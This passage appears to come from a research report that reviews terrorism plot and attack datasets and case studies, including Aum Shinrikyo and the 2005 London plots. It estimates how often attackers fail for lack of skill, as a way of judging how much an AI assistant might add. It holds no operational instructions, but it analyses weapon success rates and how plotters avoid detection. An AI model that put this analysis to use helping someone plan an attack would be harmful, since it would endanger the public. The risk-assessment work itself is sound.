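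- Jordan's failures include attackers whom someone stopped at the last moment, for example while they were carrying a device. START would label those foiled.
- Jordan counted actions on different days separately, and one man was responsible for four of the failures. Counting him once leaves 16 failures out of 19.
- About two thirds of the European perpetrators used or planned to use explosives, and only 9 per cent of incidents involved firearms.

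The stricter standard is closer to what worries people who ask whether an attack would kill, but it makes the 86 per cent unsuitable for multiplying by START's count of attempts.

In Jordan's data, the police disrupted 34 of the 41 incidents involving cells linked to a larger organisation, 23 of the 29 involving independent cells, and only 6 of the 15 by lone attackers. The other 9 lone attacks all failed. Jordan's explanation is that people without ties to a group are harder to detect, but less effective because they lack professionalism and expert support. In START's American data, by contrast, 63 per cent of confirmed or possible "lone wolves" had some success, which is consistent with 12 of 19 plots. Everyone else would then have had some success in about 13 of 102. Easier access to guns in the United States and START's looser definition of success plausibly explain the difference.

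### Simple attacks succeed more often

Weapon choice goes a long way towards explaining who gets through. Almost half of the plots in START's American data involved or were meant to involve explosives and almost a third were armed assaults, but the armed assaults succeeded more often. *American jihadi terrorism* allows a rougher comparison by weapon. Its percentages imply the following counts, leaving out the sniper killings and the plots with no known weapon:

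| Weapon | Deadly attacks | Unsuccessful plots | Share that were deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 2 | 146 | 1% |
| Gun | 13 | 52 | 20% |
| Knife or sharp object | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Aircraft or other vehicle | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Other, including CBRN | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| All | 24 | 217 | 10% |

About 1 in 74 bomb plots killed someone, compared with 1 in 5 gun plots. The two deadly bombings were presumably the World Trade Center attack of 1993 and the Boston Marathon attack of 2013, both of which the study describes.

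The table measures the combined effect of skill, policing and counting rules, so this large difference does not show how much harder one weapon is to use than the other. Police action ended more than 92 per cent of the unsuccessful plots, and only about 8 per cent failed without it. Some plotters may have chosen bombs only because an undercover officer offered them a fake one. The study also counts each target of a plot separately, so one plotter's list of more than 20 targets adds more than 20 entries to the unsuccessful column.

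The broadest evidence that complicated attacks fail more often comes from the American Terrorism Study, a database built mainly from federal court records since 1980. In *Sequencing Terrorists’ Precursor Behaviors*, Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues compared the outcomes of up to 522 incidents, depending on the question. They counted all unsuccessful incidents as "failed", including plots that the police stopped, and graded sophistication by type of weapon. Of the least sophisticated incidents, 21 per cent failed, compared with 53 per cent of the moderately sophisticated and 49 per cent of the most sophisticated.

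Incidents planned for 20 days or less were unsuccessful 24 per cent of the time, compared with a little over 50 per cent for those planned for longer. Of the incidents with at most two recorded preparatory acts, 32 per cent were unsuccessful, compared with 72 per cent of those with six or more.

In the first two patterns, the failure rate rises and then levels off. It more than doubles between the simplest attacks and anything harder, but it is no higher for highly sophisticated attacks than for moderately sophisticated ones, or for plots planned over a year than for those planned over two months. This is surprising if the main obstacle is technical difficulty, which should keep growing. However, the highest sophistication grade covers very different kinds of attack, including those using biological weapons and those using aircraft.

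Longer planning could make a plot more likely to fail even if the plotters never made a mistake, because it gives others more time to discover them. If the chance of discovery were, say, 5 per cent each month, a one-month plot would have a 95 per cent chance of going unnoticed and a one-year plot a 54 per cent chance. Discovery may also raise the count of preparatory acts, rather than the reverse, because an informant's recordings give prosecutors a long list of acts, while court records contain less about someone nobody was watching. The database covers only people prosecuted in federal courts, so it probably omits attackers who died in the act and had no accomplices.

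Smith and colleagues tested one variable at a time, and their own breakdown by ideology shows how much that can hide:

| Incidents by | Most sophisticated weapons | Planned for 96 days or more | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental extremists | 4% | 29% | 22% |
| Far-left extremists | 92% | 78% | 24% |
| Far-right extremists | 50% | 47% | 40% |
| Al-Qaeda and its affiliates or sympathisers | 71% | 76% | 75% |
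| Islamic State sympathisers | 40% | 19% | 75% |

Far-left attackers used the most sophisticated weapons and took the longest to plan, but succeeded about as often as environmental extremists, who mostly used simple methods. Islamic State sympathisers planned quickly and used simpler weapons than al-Qaeda's, but failed just as often. Neither result would be expected if sophistication were the main cause of failure. Much of the far-left activity dates from earlier decades, before prevention became the FBI's first priority, and policing probably explains much of the gap in success between far-left attackers and jihadists.

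Ideology may also explain why larger groups failed less often than lone actors. Smith and colleagues found that 35 per cent of incidents with four or more participants were unsuccessful, against 49 per cent of those with one. They had predicted the opposite because larger groups are easier to detect. They suggest that a group can spread the preparation over several people, so that none attracts much attention. But ideology could also account for the difference, because environmental and far-left extremists, who had the highest success rates, rarely worked alone, while most al-Qaeda-inspired incidents had a single participant.

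More complex attacks fail more often in these data, but little of this can be attributed to lack of skill. An assistant that made a complex attack easier to carry out would remove one reason such attacks fail. The plotters would still need time and materials, both of which can lead police to them. An assistant that also shortened the preparation might reduce the chance of detection.

### What attack counts leave out

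To estimate how much plotting never becomes an attack, researchers have to compare plot datasets with attack datasets. In his University of Oslo keynote, Nesser described a comparison of the Global Terrorism Database with plot datasets that covered at least 15 years. He used "plot attrition" for the share of attack-related activity missing from the attack data, and put the yearly average at about 50 per cent in Europe and 75 per cent in the United States. These rates imply one foiled plot for every attack in Europe and three in the United States, although Nesser gave two for Europe, which would be an attrition rate of 67 per cent. START's 121 plots fit the American figure, since 96 of them (79 per cent) had no successful element.

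Estimates for other times and places are also high:

- *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023), which presents the Norwegian chronology as a public dataset, found that counting only attacks would miss 58.2 per cent of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe.
- Israel reported that it stopped about 70 per cent of Palestinian suicide bombings in the early 2000s, according to Nesser.
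- For the kingdom of Jordan, Nesser put the share of plots foiled at nearly 85 per cent. Gråtrud (2021), in *Urban Terrorism in the Arab World*, has since published a dataset of jihadist plots there from 1994 to 2018.

Attrition measured this way still omits people who considered an attack and dropped the idea. Nesser includes a foiled plot only if there is sound evidence of at least two of three things: who the perpetrator was, what the target was and what preparations had begun. If most of those who dropped the idea did so because they knew they lacked the skill, the largest group that an AI assistant could influence is missing from every dataset. That possibility is hard to rule out or measure.

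Completed attacks are also an unrepresentative sample of plots. According to a 2016 Norwegian study that Nesser cites, single actors went undetected in 57 per cent of cases and groups in 26 per cent. The plots dataset shows attacks trending towards small operations by individuals, while networks kept planning large ones that the authorities foiled. One was the 2006 plot to bring down several airliners flying from Britain across the Atlantic, which is absent from the Global Terrorism Database. Nesser estimated that it could have killed more people than jihadists had killed in Europe since the 1990s. A severity estimate based only on completed attacks leaves out such plots, even though this one might have gone ahead if detection had been slightly less likely.

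Attrition varies by country, so researchers can't scale up attack counts by the same factor everywhere. Nesser reported that Britain foiled 74 per cent of its plots and France 41 per cent. If each country had 100 plots, 26 would go ahead in Britain and 59 in France. Someone who looked only at attacks would conclude that France had more than twice as much jihadist terrorism, and might look for the cause in French society, when the difference was in how many plots each country stopped.

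Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023), in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, tested whether this problem affects research in practice. They examined how closely plots and attacks correlate and analyzed jihadism in Europe with each as the outcome. They found that common research designs for predicting terrorism could give different results for plots than for attacks, and that adding a measure of how capable each state's security services are did not solve the problem. They recommend plot data as the more complete measure, despite its limitations.

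Attack counts alone can also mislead anyone trying to measure the effect of AI. Attacks could rise because AI assistants made plotters more capable or because police found fewer plots. They could stay level while plotting rose if detection improved. Counting foiled plots helps distinguish these cases, though that count depends on how hard police look.

### Plots since 2022

The newest European plot data suggest that attrition among jihadists is now above Nesser's average. Europol counted 42 foiled and 20 completed jihadist attacks from 2023 to 2025, a foiled share of 68 per cent, in an EU that no longer includes Britain. In the United States, START's database of events from 2023 to 2025 has a foiled share of 42 per cent. This is not comparable with the 82 per cent in START's earlier study of jihadists, because the database covers more than terrorism.

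The plotters have been getting younger. A 2025 analysis in CTC Sentinel, a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, covers thwarted jihadist plots in Europe from January 2022 to March 2025 and focuses on minors. Some experts believe minors have led the surge in jihadist terrorism in Europe since the Hamas attack of October 2023. In one case, authorities in Graz, Austria, arrested a suspect for plotting to attack a priest, or people in a supermarket or a square, with a knife and an axe.

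A teenager planning a knife attack needs very little technical knowledge, unlike a cell trying to build a bomb, so if the police had not intervened, the outcome would have depended mostly on resolve, the victims' resistance and chance. The larger the share of foiled plots that resemble the one in Graz, the less reason there is to think that the plotters would have failed for lack of skill, and the less an AI assistant could add by supplying it. However, foiled plots alone cannot give a failure rate, and teenagers may be more likely than adults to fail at more complicated attacks, since they usually have less money and training.

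## Studies of lone attackers

Lone actors have no colleague to supply a skill they lack, so an AI assistant could plausibly make more difference to them than to an organised group. Several research teams have each coded between a few dozen and a little over a hundred cases in detail, including how the attackers prepared and how they came to others' attention. Attack databases mostly leave out this information.

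### A European database of lone actors

*Lone-Actor Terrorism Analysis Paper* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) examined 98 plots in 30 European countries between 2000 and 2014. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, led the project. Individuals planned 79 of the plots, pairs planned 12 and groups of three planned 7. The plots involved 124 people, 120 of whom are in the database. The study included only plotters who acted without direct support or direction from anyone else, though others could have inspired them.

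Of the 98 plots, 72 (73 per cent) led to an attack, whereas only 21 per cent of START's American jihadist plots had any success. Sampling probably explains much of this gap. RUSI's team first looked for cases in the Global Terrorism Database, which omits plots that ended before the attackers set out. The team added more cases from news searches and national experts, but Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that plots abandoned or stopped early often never become public. The true share of lone plots that end in an attack is therefore probably well below 73 per cent.

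In this database, 76 per cent of plots killed nobody and 58 per cent injured nobody, but both figures include the 26 plots that never became attacks. If those 26 hurt no one, about 48 of the 72 launched attacks (two thirds) killed nobody and about 31 injured nobody.

The two-thirds figure is not a rate of competence failure, because some attackers may not have been trying to kill. For instance, after the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in London in 2013, some British right-wing plotters turned to arson and the bombing of Islamic centres.

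### One attacker accounts for much of the harm

Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011, first with a bomb in Oslo and then in a shooting on the island of Utøya. The database records the two attacks as one entry, which accounts for 39 per cent of all the deaths. Excluding that entry lowers the average number of deaths per plot from 1.99 to 1.22 and the average number of injuries from 4.58 to 2.13.

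Including Breivik also makes right-wing plotters look far deadlier than religiously inspired ones. Right-wing plotters caused 94 of the 195 deaths (48 per cent), and religiously inspired plotters caused 16 (8 per cent). Without Breivik, the right-wing total is 17, and each group accounts for about 14 per cent of the remaining deaths.

Neither average is a good basis for a forecast. The higher one depends on a single man, but leaving him out means assuming that nothing similar will happen again.

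Weapons explain more of the variation than ideology does. All the plots identified as using only firearms led to an attack, as did 92 per cent of those with bladed weapons, but only 45 per cent of those with explosives. Firearms caused 89 per cent of the deaths, and explosives caused 4 per cent, or about 8 deaths. *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism*, a research note by the same team (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016), attributes 8 deaths to Breivik's bomb, so no other lone actor in the database killed anyone with explosives in fifteen years. The published average of 0.57 deaths per explosives attack implies about 14 such attacks, of which about 13 killed nobody.

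Ellis and colleagues suggest that explosives are hard to obtain or make without being noticed, and that effective ones are hard to make. The low death toll among attacks that went ahead points to the difficulty of making an effective explosive, because those plotters had already avoided detection. It is some of the clearest evidence in the database that lack of skill limits harm.

The evidence on military experience is more mixed. Plotters who had it killed an average of 2.29 people each, compared with 1.47 for the others. Without Breivik, who had no military experience, the average for the others falls to 0.68. The authorities prevented 18 per cent of the attacks planned by people with military experience and 36 per cent of the rest. But only about 23 people in the database had this background, so the 18 per cent probably represents about four of them. Ellis and colleagues thought that military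 experience might help plotters avoid detection, but did not claim to have established that it caused the difference.

### How the authorities found them

Religiously inspired plots led to an attack 75 per cent of the time and right-wing plots 55 per cent. The religiously inspired plotters may have been more effective, or the police may have been better at finding right-wing plotters. Ellis and colleagues thought the way plots came to light counted against the second explanation. Chance played a part in uncovering 40 per cent of the right-wing plotters who were not identified during or just after an attack, whereas intelligence work led to 88 per cent of the interventions against religiously inspired plotters.

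Some of the men were discovered by chance. One was seriously hurt while testing a device, and his injuries aroused suspicion. Police found another man's bomb-making while searching his home for indecent images of children, and caught a third after arresting him for urinating on a railway platform.

Only the first of these cases is a competence failure. The other two men were careless or unlucky in ways unrelated to their weapons. A dataset with a single label for each outcome might well record the first case as foiled, because a police search ended the plot. Recording how each plot was discovered, as well as who stopped it, would make competence failures easier to count.

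The numbers are too small to settle whether religiously inspired plotters were more effective. Only 14 right-wing and 9 religiously inspired plots ended before an attack. Ellis and colleagues also believe they missed some right-wing attacks that the authorities or the press treated as hate crimes. If so, the true share of right-wing plots that led to an attack is higher than 55 per cent.

### Poor secrecy and early leakage

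Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues studied fewer people in more detail in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (2018). They took the 43 best-documented cases from an earlier set of 119 lone actors and added 12 others, giving 55 cases from Europe and North America. They coded each case on 198 variables covering motive, capability and timing. Unlike RUSI's team, they excluded pairs and trios because they counted two people who conspire as a group.

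Of the 55, 74 per cent carried out an attack, and the authorities arrested the rest at an advanced stage of preparation. The study reports that 13 per cent of attacks failed in execution. That means about five failures if the percentage is of the 41 attackers, or seven if it is of all 55 people, so roughly one attack in seven failed. This is lower than the 32 per cent of uninterrupted plots that failed at least in part in START's data. But Schuurman and colleagues chose cases for the amount of information available, and there is far more information about a completed attack than about a plot that comes to nothing.

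Only 26 per cent of the 55 took steps to keep the plot secret, although there was no information on this for another 18 per cent. While 62 per cent chose firearms, only 35 per cent had firearms training, 33 per cent practised shooting alone and 15 per cent had a military or paramilitary background. Information on training and practice was missing for about a third of the cases. Lack of money seems to have been a smaller obstacle, as only 13 per cent are known to have sought funds beyond their existing income.

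Schuurman and colleagues found that 86 per cent of the plotters also told others about their extremist convictions, and 58 per cent gave others the impression that they were involved in something suspicious and potentially violent. A third expressed a wish to carry out an unspecified attack, and 26 per cent revealed specific intentions. These disclosures often began months or even years before the attack, and usually before most of the practical preparation.

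Other studies found very different rates of leakage. Ellis and colleagues found leakage by 46 per cent of the people in the RUSI database. In *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, a systematic review of 109 publications, Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder report that Hamm and Spaaij found leakage in 84 per cent of American cases before September 2001 and 76 per cent afterwards. They also cite Gill and Corner's work on 111 lone actors, in which 96 per cent of those who targeted the public leaked parts of the plot or their extremist beliefs, compared with 83 per cent of those who chose high-value targets.

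*What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, by Paul Gill and colleagues, covers 49 people who carried out or planned lone-actor attacks in the UK between 1995 and 2015. Analysts at a British counter-terrorism unit coded police files, intelligence reports and interviews with case officers, evidence that most researchers never see. Thirty-six of them (73 per cent) had expressed a desire to hurt others. For 31 (63 per cent), an identifiable bystander had noticed something worrying without knowing the plan or sharing its aims.

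The table puts these rates beside what each study counted:

| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Schuurman and colleagues | Told others of extremist convictions | 86% |
| Schuurman and colleagues | Aroused suspicion of violent activity | 58% |
| Schuurman and colleagues | Revealed specific intentions | 26% |
| Ellis and colleagues | Showed extreme views or an intention to act | 46% |
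| Ellis and colleagues | Showed an intention to act or shared details | About 30% |
| Gill and colleagues | Expressed a desire to hurt others | 73% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of leakage. Within the sample of 55 people, the rate falls from 86 to 26 per cent as the definition narrows from talking about beliefs to revealing a specific plan. In the RUSI database, 46 per cent leaked something. Of those, 35 per cent revealed only their ideology, 44 per cent gave some sign of an intention to act and 21 per cent shared details of the attack. The last two groups together make up about 30 per cent of the database.

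Differing definitions don't fully explain the gap between the studies' rates. RUSI counted any sign of extreme views, yet its rate is barely half the 86 per cent that Schuurman and colleagues found for voicing convictions. The quality of the information probably explains much of the remaining gap. RUSI's team relied on public sources, which may omit a remark to a friend, while Schuurman and colleagues deliberately chose well-documented cases.

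Kenyon and colleagues' review suggests that leakage is more common in the United States than in Europe. That may be true. The police files cover only the UK, which supplied 39 of RUSI's 98 plots, but they show a high rate on a fairly narrow measure. With better records, the European rate might be much closer to the American one.

Leakage does not always lead to detection. Among the 55 people in the study by Schuurman and colleagues, 86 per cent voiced their convictions and 74 per cent attacked, so at least 60 per cent did both. Almost half came into contact with the authorities while preparing, often over unrelated offences, and the authorities suspected 27 per cent of involvement in terrorism. Since most people who express extremist views never attack anyone, remarks that stand out after an attack would often have been hard to act on beforehand.

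Leakage is not always a competence failure. Kenyon and colleagues describe research suggesting that some attackers value recognition more than secrecy, and Gill's argument that an attacker who says nothing beforehand risks being dismissed as insane. Better know-how would do little to change either motive. Kenyon and colleagues also report that leakage rates fell over time in two studies, so older figures may overstate how often plotters leak their plans today.

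Schuurman and colleagues warn that the few lone attackers who keep quiet about their plans, such as Breivik and the American serial bomber Ted Kaczynski, are among the most dangerous. Carefulness and ability therefore seem to go together, so multiplying the average chance of escaping detection by the average death toll would understate the expected harm.

In Schuurman and colleagues' timeline, many lone actors seem to want to do something, and start gathering the means, before they give much thought to what it will be. The researchers infer that people may fit their intentions to what they think they can do. If so, an assistant that made people feel capable could raise the attempt rate even if its advice did little to make attempts more likely to succeed.

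### Are lone attackers less effective than groups?

Spaaij found that lone actors carried out 1.8 per cent of terrorist attacks in 15 countries from 1968 to 2010, according to the review by Kenyon and colleagues. He thought their attacks killed few people because their abilities fell short of their intentions. Schuurman and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of 0.62 deaths per lone-actor attack and about 1.60 per group attack.

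The 1.8 per cent is out of date as a baseline for Europe, where lone actors carried out more than half of the completed attacks that EU countries reported in 2025. It is also a share of all attacks, so a country where a large organisation carries out hundreds of attacks will have a tiny lone-actor share even if it has many lone actors.

Studies disagree about whether lone attackers complete their plans less often than others:

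| Data | Measure | Lone individuals | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| START, American jihadist plots | Some success | 63% | About 13% |
| RUSI, European plots | Attack launched | 76% | 63% (pairs and threes) |
| Smith and colleagues, American federal cases | Successful | 51% | 65% (four or more people) |
| England and Wales, convicted attackers | Completed the plan | 30% | 40% (pairs), 41% (groups) |

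START's success rate of 63.2 per cent for lone wolves is consistent with the finding that lone attackers are less lethal, because START's definition of success does not depend on the number of deaths. A lone attacker may be more likely to go through with a simple attack and still kill fewer people.

Multiplying START's success rates by the older death figures gives about 0.4 deaths per lone plot and 0.2 per team plot. Lone plots would then be more dangerous on average, even though each lone attack was less deadly. The calculation is only an illustration and should not be used for forecasting, because it mixes American jihadist plots with attacks from other places and times.

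Simple weapons help explain the high success rate. Ellis and Pantucci (2016), researchers on the same project, note in *Lone-Actor Terrorism Policy Paper 4* that Islamic State encouraged its supporters to use readily available means. They read this as an implicit admission that simple attacks are more likely to succeed.

How deadly a simple attack is depends on which weapons are easy to get. In the RUSI database, lone actors in Great Britain killed two people, neither with a firearm, while four firearms attacks in France killed 19. Guns are easier to obtain in the United States, and Phillips found lone actors there significantly more lethal than lone actors in other countries or than groups, depending on the comparison. Turner, Chermak and Freilich found that lone actors in the United States committed more severe attacks than other terrorists, especially when injuries were counted as well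 as deaths. The claim that lone attackers are less lethal does not hold everywhere.

Sampling is the other part of the explanation. START's data include foiled plots, and Nesser's European figures suggest that groups are easier to catch. Comparisons of deaths per attack leave out the group plots that police foiled. The group attacks they do count span several decades and include some by experienced organisations, which have little in common with a few American sympathisers planning together.

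Some of START's gap may also come from how cases were labelled. A suspect who plots with an undercover officer believes he has a partner, so researchers might not count him as a lone wolf. If they didn't, sting cases, which the police control from the start, would lower the success rate for teams. Lone plotters who give up are also less likely to be noticed than teams that do, which would make the lone success rate too high. START has since coded 1,433 ideologically motivated American crimes from 1990 to 2021, including successful, failed and foiled plots, so researchers could check whether the result holds beyond jihadists.

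*An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) used specialist risk assessments of convicted offenders to compare 143 attackers sentenced between 1983 and 2021. Of these, 44 had acted alone, 20 in pairs and 79 in groups, according to Nottingham Trent University's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* (2024). The police and security services thwarted most of the plots in all three categories, so the lower completion rate for lone attackers in this sample does not directly measure their skill.

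The difference between lone attackers and groups is also too small to be sure of. The percentages correspond to about 13 of the 44 lone attackers and 32 of the 79 group members. If both had the same underlying completion rate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than one time in five. The real uncertainty is greater because the study counted people rather than plots, and members of the same group may share a single outcome.

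The sample includes only people convicted in court, so it also leaves out attackers who died. The four men who carried out the London bombings of 7 July 2005 are missing for that reason, although their plot was among the deadliest in the period. Their absence makes groups look less effective than they were, but the sample also leaves out lone attackers who died.

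## Case studies of trained, educated and well-funded attackers who failed

Datasets record how plots ended but seldom which ability the attackers lacked. Individual cases can help identify the missing ability, especially when the attackers had an advantage most plotters lack, such as training, a scientific education or millions of dollars. If they still failed, that advantage was not enough by itself. These cases cannot show how common such failures are, because researchers choose them for being well documented.

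### Written knowledge and practical skill

In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010), the political scientist Michael Kenney uses the ancient Greek words *techne* and *métis* to distinguish two kinds of knowledge in terrorism. *Techne* is technical knowledge that can be written down as explicit steps, and it is the same everywhere. *Métis* is practical skill that people build through experience, and it varies from place to place. A trainee surgeon can read how to perform an operation, but needs years of supervised practice to do it well. Attackers can likewise get techne from manuals or lessons, but they become competent only through practice.

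Kenney's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008) concluded that terrorists learn mostly through hands-on training from other terrorists, and that the internet plays a small role. The report draws on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, the sites of the London bombings of 2005 and the Madrid train bombings of 2004. Kenney interviewed militants, including former Guantánamo detainees and members of the British Islamist group al-Muhajiroun, as well as dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts. He also read court documents from both countries.

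Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, argued that online material spreads plenty of techne but passes on experience poorly, and that this is probably one reason al-Qaeda had made little use of the internet for training. A second academic paper from 2010 examined militants' mistakes in Britain and Spain. It included successful attacks because a sample of well-publicised failures would contain too many incompetent attackers.

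Kenney kept the interviewees anonymous, so nobody else can check what they told him. His evidence also predates AI assistants. Unlike a manual, an assistant can try to help a reader who gets stuck, so his finding about online documents may not fully apply to assistants.

Métis includes familiarity with a place as well as a feel for a technique, and two of the hijackers of 11 September 2001 lacked that familiarity. Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, and al-Qaeda first intended them to be pilots. In California they struggled to rent a flat, learn English and complete flight training. Al-Qaeda gave the pilots' roles to men who had lived in Germany for years and knew how to get by in the West. The plot survived because the organisation had other people to call on, an advantage a lone actor lacks.

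Kenney also argues that attackers need practice to avoid mistakes, but that practising gives the police more chances to notice them. Where the police are watchful, plotters practise less and then make more of the mistakes that give them away.

### Five failures

| Case | What the attackers had | Stage of failure | Outcome | Part played by detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 21 July 2005 | Reported training abroad | Final act | No deaths | None until afterwards |
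| New York subway, 2009 | Training from al-Qaeda | Preparation | Arrests before any attack | Decisive |
| Times Square, 2010 | Training in Pakistan | Final act | Nobody hurt | Indirect |
| London and Glasgow, 2007 | Medical degrees | Final act | One attacker died | None until afterwards |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons, 1990–1993 | Money, scientists and years of work | Probably acquisition | No known casualties | Interrupted the work |

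On 21 July 2005, four men tried to bomb three Underground trains and a bus in London, two weeks after bombers had killed 52 people there. Their devices failed, and police caught them within about a week. Prosecutors said at trial that the group's leader had gone to Pakistan some months before the attack to fight or train. The defendants claimed they had staged the failure as a protest and never meant to hurt anyone, which would mean it was not a competence failure, but the jury convicted them of conspiracy to murder.

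Training alone cannot explain why this attack failed and the earlier one succeeded, because two of the 7 July bombers had also trained in Pakistan, according to Kenney. "Training" may also mean anything from a few days at a camp to months of instruction. Kenney argues that even the best al-Qaeda camps taught guerrilla warfare that was of limited use in a Western city.

Faisal Shahzad, who tried to set off a car bomb in Times Square in May 2010, had trained in Pakistan and then acted on his own. The political scientist Risa Brooks discusses the case in *An Exaggerated Threat* (Cato Unbound, 2012). Shahzad was apparently the only person since 2001 to have prepared an attack in the United States without the police already knowing of him. Brooks argues that he worried so much about attracting attention that he chose a harder method than he could manage. If so, the police contributed to the failure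 without detecting the plot. START would classify such a plot as "failed", which doesn't show how security affected the skill the attack required.

In Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, by contrast, lack of skill led to detection. Zazi had received instruction from al-Qaeda overseas, but he ran into difficulty during preparation and emailed contacts abroad for help. According to Brooks, investigators intercepted the messages. A dataset would record this as a foiled plot rather than a failure of skill. This is the only one of the five cases in which better advice at the right moment might have changed the outcome. Even that is uncertain because John Mueller and Mark Stewart, whose collection of American cases appears below, describe Zazi and his two friends as under surveillance throughout.

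The attackers in London and Glasgow in June 2007 included medical doctors. Their car bombs in London did not go off, and when they drove a vehicle into the terminal at Glasgow airport the next day, the only person who died was one of the attackers. Kenney contrasts them with the 7 July 2005 bombers, whom he calls petty criminals, and concludes that well-educated people do not necessarily make good terrorists. A medical degree shows that someone can absorb a lot of written knowledge and follow a careful procedure, so the case is good evidence that general ability does not substitute for practice in the specific task. However, the contrast is weaker than Kenney suggests, because two of the 2005 bombers had been to training camps and their leader had worked in a school.

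### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more resources of almost every kind than any other attacker in these cases. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had begun doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a physician.

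Most of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) drew on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row. The Japanese authorities had apparently never questioned the leaders closely about biological weapons, because that programme had hurt nobody. The political scientist Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, discussed its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

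The cult worked on two biological agents. In 1990 it spread material from trucks near targets including the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament, and from 1992 it tried again with a different agent. As far as anyone can tell, no one fell ill, including the members who exposed themselves by accident. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained an agent capable of causing harm. Even if it had, he expects it would have struggled to produce the agent, protect its own members and deliver it. If he is right, expert help with any single stage would have changed little, because several others would probably still have stopped the cult.

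Danzig attributed part of the failure to a lack of the kind of knowledge Kenney calls métis. The chief biologist had studied viruses and had little experience with bacteria, and at the report's launch Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". He thought people with suitable training could rely more on established procedures for chemical weapons, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report published by the Center for a New American Security.

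The cult also pursued chemical weapons, which eventually replaced the biological ones. Its sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, but did not bring about the apocalypse the cult wanted. Such substitution complicates any forecast based on the difficulty of one weapon. Aum would appear only as a failure in a dataset of biological plots, but a dataset of all attacks would count it among the few groups to have killed with a chemical weapon.

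Aum's management was also poor. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out attacks personally, even driving the trucks, and they exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. He seems to have resumed the biological work in 1992 on a whim, not in response to any outside event. Bleek judges that the cult's failures owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of biological weapons, and warns that a later group might be less inept. The case therefore gives only weak evidence about what a well-run group with the same money could do, but it does show that a group with scientists and money can still be incompetent.

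The Danzig project's report describes the Japanese police as "remarkably lax", but they disrupted the programme without knowing about it. In 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. Neighbours later complained about a foul smell from a building where the cult was releasing material. The police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

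This laxity let Aum keep trying for years, which none of the other four sets of attackers could do. Shahzad and the men of 21 July had one attempt and were in custody within days, and the 2007 attackers had two attempts a day apart. Bleek reports that repeated failure did not deter the cult and that the lack of consequences emboldened it. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of working and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 41 per cent chance of at least one success. The chance of success per attempt therefore matters less than it seems when a group can keep trying, and how long it can keep trying depends mainly on the police.

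Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

### Are most plotters inept?

Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks that people like these are typical. In *The Terrorism Delusion* (2012), Mueller and Stewart examined 50 cases of Islamist extremism that had come to light since September 2001 and that targeted, or seemed to target, the United States. The researchers who wrote up the cases described nearly all the plotters with words such as "incompetent", "amateurish" and "dopey". One group's list of targets included a military base that did not exist. Mueller and Stewart judged that plotters who talked of toppling skyscrapers or bringing down the Brooklyn Bridge were nowhere near able to do it.

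They also point out that no terrorist had managed to detonate even a primitive bomb in the United States since 2001, compared with 60 to 70 terrorist incidents a year in the 1970s, most of them bombings. This drop is hard to explain if scarce information is what holds attackers back, since the bombers of the 1970s had no internet. Tighter control of materials, closer policing and a different sort of plotter are all possible explanations. Mueller and Stewart (2013), in *Hapless, Disorganized, and Irrational*, put the deaths from hundreds of incidents in the 1970s at only 72, though many of the attackers may not have been trying to kill.

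Mueller and Stewart sorted the 50 cases into four types, and their list gives these totals:

| Type of case | Cases |
|---|---|
| A connection that might have grown into a plot | 3 |
| A plot that the authorities disrupted | 16 |
| A plot that the authorities largely created or helped along | 24 |
| An attack that someone carried out or attempted | 7 |

Only the last seven tested the attackers' abilities. Three were shootings, which killed 16 people. In another, a former student drove a car into people on a university campus and injured nine. The remaining three were attempts to bomb two airliners and Times Square, and they killed nobody. Militant organisations abroad had trained or equipped all three bombers, but had done neither for the four men who hurt people. The bombers had more help but attempted something much harder. This fits Jackson and Frelinger's view that success depends on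 how well the task matches the attacker's abilities, though seven cases prove little.

The 24 cases in the third row are a serious problem for Mueller's generalisation. Informants are most likely to meet people who talk openly and accept help from strangers, and careful, skilled plotters do neither. Brooks counts 18 American plots that reached some degree of readiness between September 2001 and December 2010, and informants or undercover agents were involved from the formative stage in 12 of them. Brooks writes in *From Influence to Action* (Cato Unbound, 2012) that many stings involve "very incompetent terrorists" whose plans would otherwise have stayed aspirational. Stings therefore inflate both the number of plots and the share of plotters who look hopeless.

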